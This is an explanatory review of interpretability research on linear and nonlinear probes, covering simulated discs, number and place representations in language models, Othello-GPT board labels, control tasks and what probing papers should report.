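Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, built a small simulated world called Rayworld. Two discs move in straight lines at constant speed in front of a fixed observer. At each time step the simulator casts up to 128 rays from the observer. Each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits (0.4 for one disc and 0.8 for the other), or 0 if it hits neither. The result is an image one pixel high, which the researchers call a frame (not to be confused with the coordinate frame used to label a target). The image shows depth only indirectly, through the way a nearer disc covers more rays and can hide the other.

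The models are transformers the size of Othello-GPT, trained to predict the next image. Most read and output an image as a list of pixel values. Because Othello-GPT uses tokens, Brodjian and colleagues also trained a token model on a version of the world with eight rays. They gave each of the 421 distinct images its own token, and the model predicted the next image's token, just as Othello-GPT predicts the next move.

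The continuous target was the position and velocity of both discs, eight numbers in total. The categorical target grouped together all the positions in which a disc looks the same to the observer, which gives 30 bins with eight rays. These are the probe scores for the two eight-ray models, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than a constant guess:

| Target | Probe | Frame-output model | Token-output model |
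|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | linear | 0.886 | 0.899 |
| Continuous | nonlinear | 0.932 | 0.935 |
| Categorical | linear | 0.935 | 0.940 |
| Categorical | nonlinear | 0.943 | 0.944 |

The two models' scores are all high and differ by at most 0.013. A nonlinear probe for the continuous target scored 0.919 on an untrained copy of the frame-output model, so the scores are weak evidence of what the model learned.

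### Edits that satisfy the probe but not the model

To test whether they could edit a disc's position, Brodjian and colleagues moved one disc in the simulator and changed the model's activations to match. They then compared the model's next image with the simulator's. They used three editing methods:

- Pseudoinverse injection makes the smallest change to the activations that moves a linear probe's reading to the new target. The researchers also tried weaker and stronger versions of this change.
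- Gradient steering takes 100 small steps through a nonlinear probe, much as Li and colleagues did in Othello.
- The inverse map doesn't use a probe. It is a small network that learns to predict the activations from the simulator's state, and its output replaces the model's activations at one layer.

Their edit index covers only the pixels that should change. It is +1 if the prediction matches the edited world and −1 if it still matches the old one. A second measure, fidelity, is the share of the error over the whole image that the edit removes. They count a method as successful if its index reaches 0.4 and its fidelity 0.25. These are the results for the frame-output models, with fidelity in brackets:

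| Rays | Target | Pseudoinverse injection | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | continuous | −0.02 (0.02) | −0.10 (0.03) | +0.57 (0.68) |
| 128 | categorical | −0.31 (0.02) | +0.31 (0.21) | +0.64 (0.71) |
| 8 | continuous | +0.21 (0.00) | −0.07 (0.12) | +0.71 (0.73) |
| 8 | categorical | +0.38 (0.05) | +0.46 (0.46) | +0.87 (0.73) |
| 5 | continuous | +0.14 (0.15) | −0.10 (0.14) | +0.81 (0.77) |
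| 5 | categorical | +0.51 (0.30) | +0.60 (0.54) | +0.91 (0.75) |

With continuous positions, both probe-based methods failed at every resolution. Using categories instead always helped gradient steering, but gradient steering met the standard for success only with eight and five rays. Pseudoinverse injection met that standard only with five rays, and categories made it worse at 128 rays. The token model followed the same pattern, so the pixel interface doesn't explain the failures. The token model's index for gradient steering rose from −0.08 with continuous positions to +0.48 with categories.

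Fewer rays also mean fewer bins (3,736 with 128 rays and 14 with five), so the table can't show whether coarse images or short lists of categories make editing easier. To isolate the encoding better, Brodjian and colleagues took the eight-ray model and replaced every position with the centre of its bin, but kept the regression probe. This target was the easiest to decode, with an almost perfect nonlinear probe score of 0.991, but one of the worst for editing, with a gradient steering score of −0.05. When they wrote the same bins as categories, steering scored +0.59. Evenly spaced bins that ignored what the observer sees still gave +0.35 to +0.39, although their probes scored only 0.21 to 0.54.

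Brodjian and colleagues suspect that the model draws the next image without ever working out where the discs are in two dimensions, perhaps by shifting its recent images along and gradually refining the result. When they applied the final output step to the middle layers, a rough version of the next image appeared by the third layer.

A three-pixel example shows how a regression probe can read a position correctly but give the wrong direction for editing it. Suppose the activations are (1, 0, 0) for a disc on the left, (0, 1, 0) for one in the middle and (0, 0, 1) for one on the right. A linear probe with weights (−1, 0, 1) reads these positions exactly, as −1, 0 and 1. Moving the disc from the left to the middle should raise the reading by 1, and the smallest change that does this is adding (−0.5, 0, 0.5). The result is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which the probe reads as "middle" although the middle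 pixel is dark and the outer two are half lit. A categorical probe has a separate direction for each position, so an edit can turn off the left pixel and turn on the middle one.

Training with a different viewpoint for each image made continuous positions more editable, provided that the model had to compute its activations before it received the next viewpoint. With eight rays, the index for continuous positions rose to +0.55 for pseudoinverse injection and +0.42 for gradient steering. The gain disappeared when the model could access all the earlier images after receiving the viewpoint. The same target can therefore suit one model and not another, even if both learn from the same moving discs.

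Categorical targets don't guarantee success either. Brodjian and colleagues trained models on Othello and some simpler variants, and probed them with relative labels. All three methods worked on ordinary Othello, with indices of +0.81 to +0.83. One variant keeps the usual rule for placing discs but never flips them, so every game fills in the same checkerboard pattern in a different order. Probes for this variant were perfect, even on an untrained network, but every edit failed. A disc's square determines its colour in this game, so the model doesn't have to represent colour separately.

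In another variant without flips, a player may place a disc next to any disc of the same colour. An inverse map fitted at move 20 worked at nearby even-numbered moves but failed at odd ones, when the other player moves. A model that stored fixed colours would produce this pattern, because the map used relative labels. But a map from fixed colours, fitted to all moves, also failed, so it isn't clear which frame of reference the model uses.

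### Numbers as values or as digits

A model could represent the number 833 as a quantity or as the digits 8, 3 and 3. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) tested whether models represent the quantity in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. They wrote 9,000 addition questions using numbers with 2 to 10 digits, and trained linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number from the activations at its last digit. In two Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, R² was high at every layer. Probes with a hidden layer had no clear advantage, so Zhu and colleagues concluded that the models encode value linearly. But at every layer, fewer than half of the probes' estimates were within 1% of the true number.

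R² is a lenient measure for numbers that span nine orders of magnitude. If numbers of every length are equally common, as in this dataset, a predictor that only counts digits gets an R² of about 0.99. Even an R² of 0.9999 would leave a typical error of about 6%. The earliest probes seem to have relied on length, since their predictions for numbers of the same length fell into horizontal bands.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, probed for digits instead. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2,000, one at a time, and trained a circular probe for each digit. The probe is a linear map from the activations to two numbers, and its target for a digit t is a point on a circle:

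(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

The ten digits are spaced 36 degrees apart on a circle, so 9 is next to 0. The researchers read each digit from the angle of the probe's output.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Levy and Geva |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 2 to 10 digits, in addition questions | up to 2,000, on their own |
| Target | logarithm of the value | each digit, as a point on a circle |
| Measure of precision | reading within 1% of the number | every digit correct |
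| Score | below 50% at every layer | 91% (Llama), 92% (Mistral), averaged over layers |

The circular probes did far worse in most other bases, usually scoring below 20%. Treating the whole number as a position on one large circle worked less than about 1% of the time. Base 5 was an exception, with scores of 67% and 72%, which Levy and Geva don't explain. Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999, so its tokens don't force it to separate the digits.

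A small error in value can be a large error in digits. If the correct number is 500, 499 is off by 0.2% but has every digit wrong, while 600 is off by 20% but has only one digit wrong. Even a value probe accurate to within 1% doesn't determine whether this number's first digit is 4 or 5.

The models' own mistakes look more like digit errors. Levy and Geva found that models asked for 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. When Llama 3 added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. It also compared numbers that differed only in the units digit (94% correct) about as accurately as numbers that differed only in the hundreds digit (92%). If it were comparing noisy values, the close pairs should have been much harder.

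Both studies also edited the activations, but they measured success differently. Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral's activations towards a larger value and got a larger answer 73% of the time, counting an increase of any size. Levy and Geva moved a digit to the opposite point on its circle, which should add 5 to the digit or subtract 5 from it, so that the prompt "375 + 0 =" would give 325. This produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, and something close in about half. Edits along the value direction that aimed for a specific number produced it less than 1% of the time. The digit edits are better evidence about precise arithmetic, although most of them did not give the exact number.

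Zhu and colleagues' own experiments also contain some evidence that models represent numbers digit by digit. While Mistral was adding 5678 and 1234, they replaced the activation at the 6 with the activation from the same position in 9999. The answer changed from 6912 to 7212, as if only the 6 had become a 9.

### Waves, magnitudes and later work

Later work complicates both accounts. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, probed the input embeddings, the vectors that models assign to tokens before the first layer. They compared four targets for the numbers from 0 to 999: the value, its logarithm, its binary digits, and a set of sine and cosine waves with different periods. They tested each probe on numbers it had not been trained on, and counted a prediction as correct only if it was the exact integer.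 The wave probe was the most accurate on nearly every model and almost perfect on most. Kadlčík and colleagues say this contradicts Zhu and colleagues' finding of a linear code, but the two studies used different vectors and different measures of success.

Levy and Geva's digit probes may be reading the same kind of waves. A wave with a period of 100 advances by 3.6 degrees per number, so the numbers from 370 to 379 cover 32.4 degrees of its circle. Neighbouring digits on a circular probe are 36 degrees apart, so without noise the probe could read the tens digit perfectly from the wave. High accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the model represents separate digits or smooth waves with periods of 10, 100 and 1,000. If it uses waves, errors in the tens digit should cluster where that digit changes, as between 369 and 370.

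Not all models encode numbers as waves. The wave probe did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, although that model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. A researcher who had tried only this probe might have concluded that the model barely represents numbers.

The encoding may also vary between layers of a model. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) examined Gemma 2 2B just before it answered three-digit additions. The hundreds digits of the correct answers formed a visible circle at layer 25 but were not clearly separated at layer 15. However, the probes in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) generalised well from one layer to others in synthetic mathematical contexts.

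Evidence for a magnitude code has also grown. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. A linear probe on Mistral 7B predicted the logarithms of such numbers with an R² above 0.998 and a median error of 2.3%, which is much too small to come from the numbers' length alone. Circular digit codes alone wouldn't explain this either, because 9 and 0 are neighbours on the circle, and a linear probe reading a digit's value from it would get an R² of only about 0.63. The models may well store both an approximate magnitude and something periodic. Kadlčík and colleagues cite a study by Kantamneni and Tegmark that found both, combined in a shape like a helix.

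The magnitude probe did worse on numbers in scientific papers, where the R² fell to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19%. Even on the synthetic questions, comparing the two predicted values was no better than guessing when the numbers were within about 15% of each other. But when Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe on the activations at the end of the question to predict which number was larger, it was 94% to 99% accurate across seven models. The models answered only 50% to 70% of the questions correctly. A probe for magnitude alone would have missed much of the information in the activations about which number was larger.

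### Places and their spelling

Places have two obvious continuous labels, latitude and longitude. As Garg describes, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) gave Llama 2 place names and trained linear probes to predict the places' coordinates from the activations at the last token. They took the probes' high R² as evidence that the model represents space.

Garg compared these scores with a floor from spelling alone. The floor predictors received only counts of the two- to four-letter sequences in each name, such as the "burg" in many town names. The last two columns show how much of the distance between the floor and a perfect score the probes recovered:

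| Places | Spelling floor, R² | Probe, 7B model | Probe, 70B model | Share recovered, 7B | Share recovered, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |

Spelling accounts for a surprising amount of the world score, but the probes still do much better. In New York City, the smaller model's probe did worse than the spelling baseline, and the larger model's score was within the baseline's margin of error (0.29 to 0.37). Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models may form a map of the city, but the larger model may instead make better use of the borough names and numbers in the strings. In their test on boroughs left out of training, the probes did only slightly better than chance.

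### What latitude and longitude assume

A linear probe for latitude and longitude assumes that the model's coordinates resemble a flat map. On such a map Fiji, at about 178 degrees east, and Samoa, at about 172 degrees west, are at opposite edges, although they are only 10 degrees apart. A model could instead place cities on a globe. With latitude φ and longitude λ, the position would then be

(cos φ cos λ, cos φ sin λ, sin φ)

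If a model represents places by their three coordinates on a globe, a linear probe could predict latitude (φ) well, because one of those coordinates, sin φ, rises steadily from pole to pole. The probe would do worse on longitude, because no weighted sum of the three coordinates increases all the way around the globe and then jumps back. The low score would reflect the use of flat-map coordinates as labels, not a lack of geographical information. Training a second probe to predict the three globe coordinates would test this.

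A linear probe that scores well on north and east coordinates doesn't show that these are the model's own axes. A probe for distance along the northeast and northwest diagonals would work just as well, because fixed, reversible linear recodings of the coordinates leave linear readability unchanged.

The model might not store continuous coordinates at all. Suppose that places are spread evenly along a line, and that a model stores only which of N equal stretches each place is in. A linear probe can then assign every place to the middle of its stretch, which gives

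R² = 1 − 1/N²

Dividing the range into three stretches is enough for an R² of 0.89, and ten stretches give 0.99. The world scores of 0.88 and 0.91 are therefore about what a probe would get by predicting each place's position only from which third of the map it is in, north to south and east to west, so a model that stored only countries or continents could produce them.

Gurnee and Tegmark raised a related concern, that a probe could compute coordinates from simpler features, so they also tested on whole regions left out of training. One could also subtract each country's average position from the labels and probe for what remains. Knowing the country would then not help, so a good score would require information about where places lie within it.

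## How to tell whether a probe's target is the model's own variable

A probe's score alone doesn't show what a model stores. A probe for latitude can score well on a model that stores only countries, and a linear probe for black and white discs can score badly on a model that stores the whole board. To find out what the model stores, researchers can propose several targets, split the data, compare linear probes with nonlinear ones, and edit the activations. This order is sensible because editing takes the most work and needs a definite target.

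### Where candidate targets come from

A good first step is to look for symmetries in the task. If a change to the situation leaves the correct output the same, a model can use less computation by storing something that the change doesn't affect. Suppose every disc on an Othello board changes colour and the turn passes to the other player. The legal moves and the labels "mine" and "theirs" stay the same, but the labels "black" and "white" swap. A researcher could have proposed "mine" and "theirs" as probe targets from this fact alone, before training any probes.

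Models don't have to use a symmetry, though. In chess, the swap also requires flipping the board top to bottom, because white pawns move up and black pawns move down. A model could number the rows from the side of the player to move, so that "my" pawns always start on the second row, but it would then have to translate every move back for one of the players, because it has to output moves as fixed squares. Karvonen, Balogh and Jelasity, and Davis and colleagues all kept the squares fixed in their probes, so their results don't show whether a chess model numbers the rows this way.

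Arithmetic gives a clearer success. Freeborn trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The answer doesn't change if one number goes up by 1 and the other goes down by 1. He split the model's table of output scores into waves of different frequencies and found most of the weight on a few of them, as expected from this symmetry. Anyone probing that model should try waves as well as plain numbers.

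Researchers can also look inside the model for candidate targets, as Nanda did when a single neuron led him to relative labels. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* automates this search with decision trees, but the trees can use only the board features that researchers supply. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but they can miss features that probes find. Cao and colleagues cite a report in which autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board features in Othello-GPT, although linear probes can read nearly the whole board. The kind of autoencoder also matters. Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal moves from how far the activations jumped between moves. The raw activations gave an AUC of about 0.68, and the best of eight kinds of autoencoder raised it to about 0.75, but only some of the eight helped.

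### Splitting the data

A hidden variable, such as whose turn it is, may change how the labels correspond to the model's internal representation. A researcher can test for this by splitting the data by that variable, training a probe on each half, and running each probe on the other half, first with the original labels and then with the labels swapped.

| Own half | Other half | Other half, labels swapped | Likely explanation |
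|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | high | the labels depend on the hidden variable |
| high | high | low | the hidden variable makes no difference |
| high | low | low | the two halves use different coordinates |
| low | low | low | wrong split, or no linear representation |

Nanda's probes for Black's and White's turns fit the top row. Hua and colleagues' probes for Othello games written with different tokens mostly fit the third, though a rotation might have made them work. A score far below chance on the other half is a good sign, because a probe can be wrong nearly every time only if it has picked up real information.

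The split alone is weaker evidence than the transfer. Two linear probes and a rule for choosing between them amount to one nonlinear probe, with the researcher supplying the nonlinear step. With enough groups, and few enough examples in each, linear probes will fit almost any labels. Transfer guards against this because a single swap has to work for every example in the other half. The split also works only if somebody thinks of the right variable, which Li and colleagues did not.

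### A gap between linear and nonlinear probes

If a nonlinear probe does much better than a linear one, either the target is wrong or the probe is computing something that the model doesn't. Van Duijn and colleagues raise the possibility that the nonlinear probes in the first Othello study computed the board themselves. Both explanations were partly right, because the model had computed the board relative to the current player and the probe was probably converting it into colours.

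The gap between linear and nonlinear probes can depend entirely on the labels. In Garg's results, adding a hidden layer to the probe helped a great deal with black/white labels but not at all with relative ones. A researcher who finds a large gap should therefore try other labels before calling the representation nonlinear.

A small gap between linear and nonlinear probe performance is weaker evidence about whether the target is the model's own variable. In Brodjian and colleagues' simulated world, linear probes for continuous positions did almost as well as nonlinear ones, but edits based on those probes failed.

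### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang tried their random-label test, called a control task, on probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, in the language model ELMo. Each word in the vocabulary got one of 45 tags at random and kept it wherever it appeared. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising which tag goes with which word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones:

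| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by over 21 points on the random one. Hewitt and Liang also found that selectivity can change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity.

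Control tasks are still in use, though they have had critics from early on. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probe accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. The ideal solver therefore memorises the tag for each word and guesses the most common tag for words it hasn't seen. This means the control measures memory for words and provides little evidence about whether a probe can work out a tag from context.

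*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that representations can't encode random labels. Its probing method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the least selective method in the study, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that needs a more complicated rule takes more bits, and the paper finds that this measure doesn't need the tuning that selectivity does.

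A control task works best when it targets a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover the correct answer when patched in. Earlier states recover it more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting only a state's position. One control gave every state at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, with an average gain in AUC of 0.284 on a Llama model and 0.263 on a Qwen model.

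Even a control like this doesn't detect a wrong frame. Suppose we shuffle each Othello square's labels among positions with the same move number. On new games, a probe could then do no better than guess the most common label for that square and move number, which scores about 62%. Linear black/white probes score about 75%, so they would look selective while revealing almost nothing about the colours of the discs.

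### Recovering a variable after its removal

Nonlinear probes cause another problem when researchers try to remove a variable from the activations before probing. Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, studied how much models of molecules represent about geometry, apart from which atoms the molecules contain. He described each molecule's composition by the proportions of five elements and the number of atoms, fitted a linear regression from these to the activations, and subtracted the prediction. As a check, he probed the remainder for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Decision-tree probes still recovered it with an R² of 0.68 to 0.95.

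A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that z is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 3, and that a network stores both z and z². Regression on z removes the first number entirely and leaves these remainders of the second:

| z | z² | What is left of z² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6/7 |
| 1 | 1 | −9/7 |
| 3 | 9 | 3/7 |

The remainders have no correlation with z, so a linear probe recovers nothing. But the three remainders are all different, so a decision tree can recover z perfectly with two thresholds.

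Steier calls the tree scores inflated and recommends linear probes after this kind of removal. That is right if the aim is to measure what a linear readout can still use. But the activations did still contain information about mass, as the tree scores indicated. It would be a mistake to treat the result as evidence about geometry.

Steier also compared isomers, molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. This holds composition constant without relying on removal, just as splitting Othello positions by turn holds the turn constant. Across 38,784 isomer pairs, a classifier using the activations left after removal was up to 94.6% accurate at predicting which molecule had the higher value of a property, while the removed part did no better than chance.

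### What a successful edit leaves open

A successful edit doesn't prove that the target is the model's own variable. Li and colleagues' edits worked even with black/white labels, which is good evidence that later layers use the board but doesn't tell us much about how the model stores it.

More constrained edits, such as Nanda and colleagues' fixed vectors, are more informative. A fixed vector for "black" would not work on every turn, because its direction would have to reverse each time. But a vector that works need not be exactly the model's own, since Chawla and colleagues could edit one game with directions from another, even though the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.67.

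Lee and colleagues count a feature as used only if editing it produces the corresponding change in the model's output. The researcher therefore has to work out the expected change, preferably before running the edit. It also helps to choose cases where two candidate targets imply different changes, and to check outputs that shouldn't change. If an edit deletes one chess piece but also degrades the model's representation of the others, its success rate overstates its precision.

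A failed edit isn't conclusive either, because it may have been too weak, been made at the wrong layer, or missed a second copy of the variable. Removal tests can help find such copies, within limits.

### Can some encoding always be made to look linear?

All these tests face the objection that a researcher with enough freedom to choose the target will always find some encoding that looks linear. If so, the success of the "mine" and "theirs" labels might show only that Nanda kept looking until something worked.

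Luck is a smaller part of this problem than it may seem. If a researcher trains probes for 1,000 meaningless yes/no targets and tests each on 1,000 new examples, each probe should be right about half the time, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The best probe should then score about 55%, so luck doesn't explain a score of 99%.

The greater danger is an encoding that supplies the information the probe is supposed to find in the model. Relative labels supply little of it, because they swap the labels on the whole board at once. If researchers could decide separately for each of the 64 squares whether to swap its label, they could correct every mistake a probe made about a disc's colour. Such an encoding would also work on new data, as long as the researchers kept choosing the swaps.

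### Random features and reverse prediction

A linear probe can recover even a sensible target from a network that has learned nothing. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) starts from the known mathematical result that a weighted sum of enough random nonlinear features can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. High linear probe accuracy might therefore show only that the network is wide.

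To tell the two cases apart, they run the probe backwards and predict the activations from the variables:

reverse R² = 1 − (squared error in predicting the activations) / (total variance of the activations)

Suppose a layer has ten numbers of equal variance, one of which is latitude, and the others are unrelated to it. A linear probe recovers latitude perfectly, but latitude predicts only a tenth of the layer's variance, so the reverse R² is 0.1.

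Kutluozen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two hidden variables. They passed the variables through 256 fixed random waves and then through a small network, which had either random weights or training to report the two variables. The random network's forward R² was already close to 1 with about 100 hidden units. With 1,024 units, the results were:

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
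|---|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The penalty discourages the network from reading a variable from a low-variance direction, so it pushes the network to devote most of its variance to the two variables. The two trained networks output the variables with equal accuracy, so reverse prediction doesn't measure how well a network has learned its task.

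The results for real models are less clear-cut. Linear probes on the image model DINOv3 recovered the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes with an R² of 0.88. The reverse R² was 0.18, compared with 0.02 for a model with random weights. A low value is expected when 12 positions have to account for everything the model represents about a picture. In one of the two drawing styles, no set of 12 variables could have scored above 0.61, and the positions scored about a third of that. Positions were easier to decode from larger versions of DINOv3, but the reverse scores were lower, so a low reverse score does not indicate a poor model.

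Reverse prediction also depends on how the variables are encoded. Kutluozen and colleagues compared trained and random networks in six combinations of model and standard dataset. In two of them, changing the encoding changed which network had the higher reverse score. The encoding would also affect the score in Othello. In the earlier formula h = m v + p u, with v and u perpendicular and equally long, the relative label m predicts half of the variance in h and the colour c predicts none.

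Kutluozen and colleagues study simulations and vision models, leaving board games and language models to later work. Their mathematical result guarantees success only for smooth targets and wide enough networks. These conditions matter in Othello, where linear probes on a copy of Othello-GPT with random weights recover little beyond which squares are empty, even though its residual stream has 512 dimensions.

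### Replies to the objection

One reply is to choose the target on one set of data, test it on another, and report the targets that failed. Testing on separate data guards against a target that succeeded by luck. Reporting the failures shows readers how long the search was, as when the Sudoku study reported its cell probes along with the unit probes that replaced them.

An input-only floor can help detect an encoding that itself does the computation credited to the model, because such an encoding should also make the target easier to predict without the model. Fresh data doesn't help with this problem. Garg's floors for the two Othello labellings were almost the same, 0.80 and 0.81, so relabelling the discs did almost none of the computation needed to track flips.

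Interventions are the best way to test whether a researcher has merely invented an encoding that fits the activations. Relabelling the data doesn't change the network, so we shouldn't expect later layers to respond to an invented encoding's directions. The relative labels are well supported because Nanda got the idea for them from a neuron, he tried one alternative frame rather than hundreds, and fixed edits along the resulting directions changed the model's moves as expected.

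### The full board or only the legal moves?

A probe can use the right frame and still describe more than the model needs. Othello-GPT has to predict legal moves, and many different boards allow the same moves. The model might therefore keep only enough of the board to work out the next move.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tested this without probes, by looking at how models generalise. The researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a model further on a small sample of games with these labels. They repeated this with many sets of labels and compared the model's predictions on other games. If the model thinks in terms of boards, two move lists that lead to the same board should get the same prediction, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones. These are the scores for the two properties, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative:

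| Network | Same board, untrained | Same board, trained on Othello | Different boards, untrained | Different boards, trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Learning Othello made four of the five networks, all except the transformer, better at treating identical boards alike. It made all five worse at telling different boards apart, and they most often confused boards that had the same legal moves. Yet the moves they predicted were mostly legal (the paper reports about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another).

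The choice of frame hardly affects the test, which depends only on whether two boards are the same. Two boards with the same relative labels have the same number of discs, so both were reached in the same number of moves. Unless a player has forfeited a turn, the same player is to move on both, so the colours match too.

However, the test doesn't contradict the linear probe results. A model can store a board that a probe reads perfectly and still score badly, because further training can also use other information in the activations, such as the order of the moves. The paper's best-known example, a wrong board with the right legal moves, came from a Mamba model rather than a transformer. Results also vary with the training games. According to Cao and colleagues, an earlier study by Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained on championship games would predict a move after one opening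 but reject it after another that led to the same board, while the model trained on random games didn't have this problem.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. They trained an Othello model and compared linear probes on squares that affect the next legal moves with probes on squares that don't. The probes did better on the relevant squares at every layer, and the gap grew with depth, but they still did better than chance on the irrelevant squares.

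To find out why a model would store irrelevant squares at all, Rofin and colleagues divided the training signal into three parts. The direct part comes from predicting the next move. Another part comes from later moves, because attention lets later positions use what the model computed earlier. The rest comes from weight sharing: the model uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at one move also runs at others. They then retrained the model and added up how much each part had pushed it towards its final representation (these are 95% intervals):

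| Training signal | Relevant squares | Irrelevant squares |
|---|---|---|
| Next move | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Later moves | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared weights | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Predicting the next move had no clear effect on the irrelevant squares, but the other two signals favoured them. The model therefore most likely tracks the whole board, but tracks squares less reliably when the next move doesn't depend on them.

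The same 2025 paper also describes a transformer trained on planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, but when the researchers trained it further to predict gravitational forces, its predictions followed no sensible law. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute this failure to the way the positions were encoded. They do not address the Othello results. In the original study, coordinates were each split into 7,000 bins, and each bin had its own initially random vector, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. A linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only about 0.86, which is too imprecise for computing distances.

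Using fewer bins improved the map the model learned. With continuous coordinates, the model didn't need to learn a map, and it predicted better than with bins when some noise was added during training. How much history the model could use then determined what it represented. It fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler did, when it had a long history, but computed forces, as Newton did, when the history was short. A probe for force would have failed on the long-history model, even though that model described the orbit correctly.

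### What a probing paper should report

Lee and colleagues' proposal to fix the model, layer, feature and dataset covers part of what readers need. A probing paper should report:

- the model, layer, token position and dataset, and the exact rule for the labels, including whose point of view they take and how they treat exceptions such as forfeited turns
- every target and encoding that the researchers tried, including the failures, and which data they used to choose among them
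- linear and nonlinear scores on the same labels, with separate scores for easy classes such as empty squares
- a floor from the input alone for each labelling, and a control task for any probe with a hidden layer
- results for each value of a suspected hidden variable, and how well the probes transfer between them
- for edits, the change they expected, the layers and strengths they tried, the effect of a random vector of the same length, and any changes that shouldn't have happened
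- reverse prediction, if the paper claims that a variable organises the representation and not just that a probe can read it
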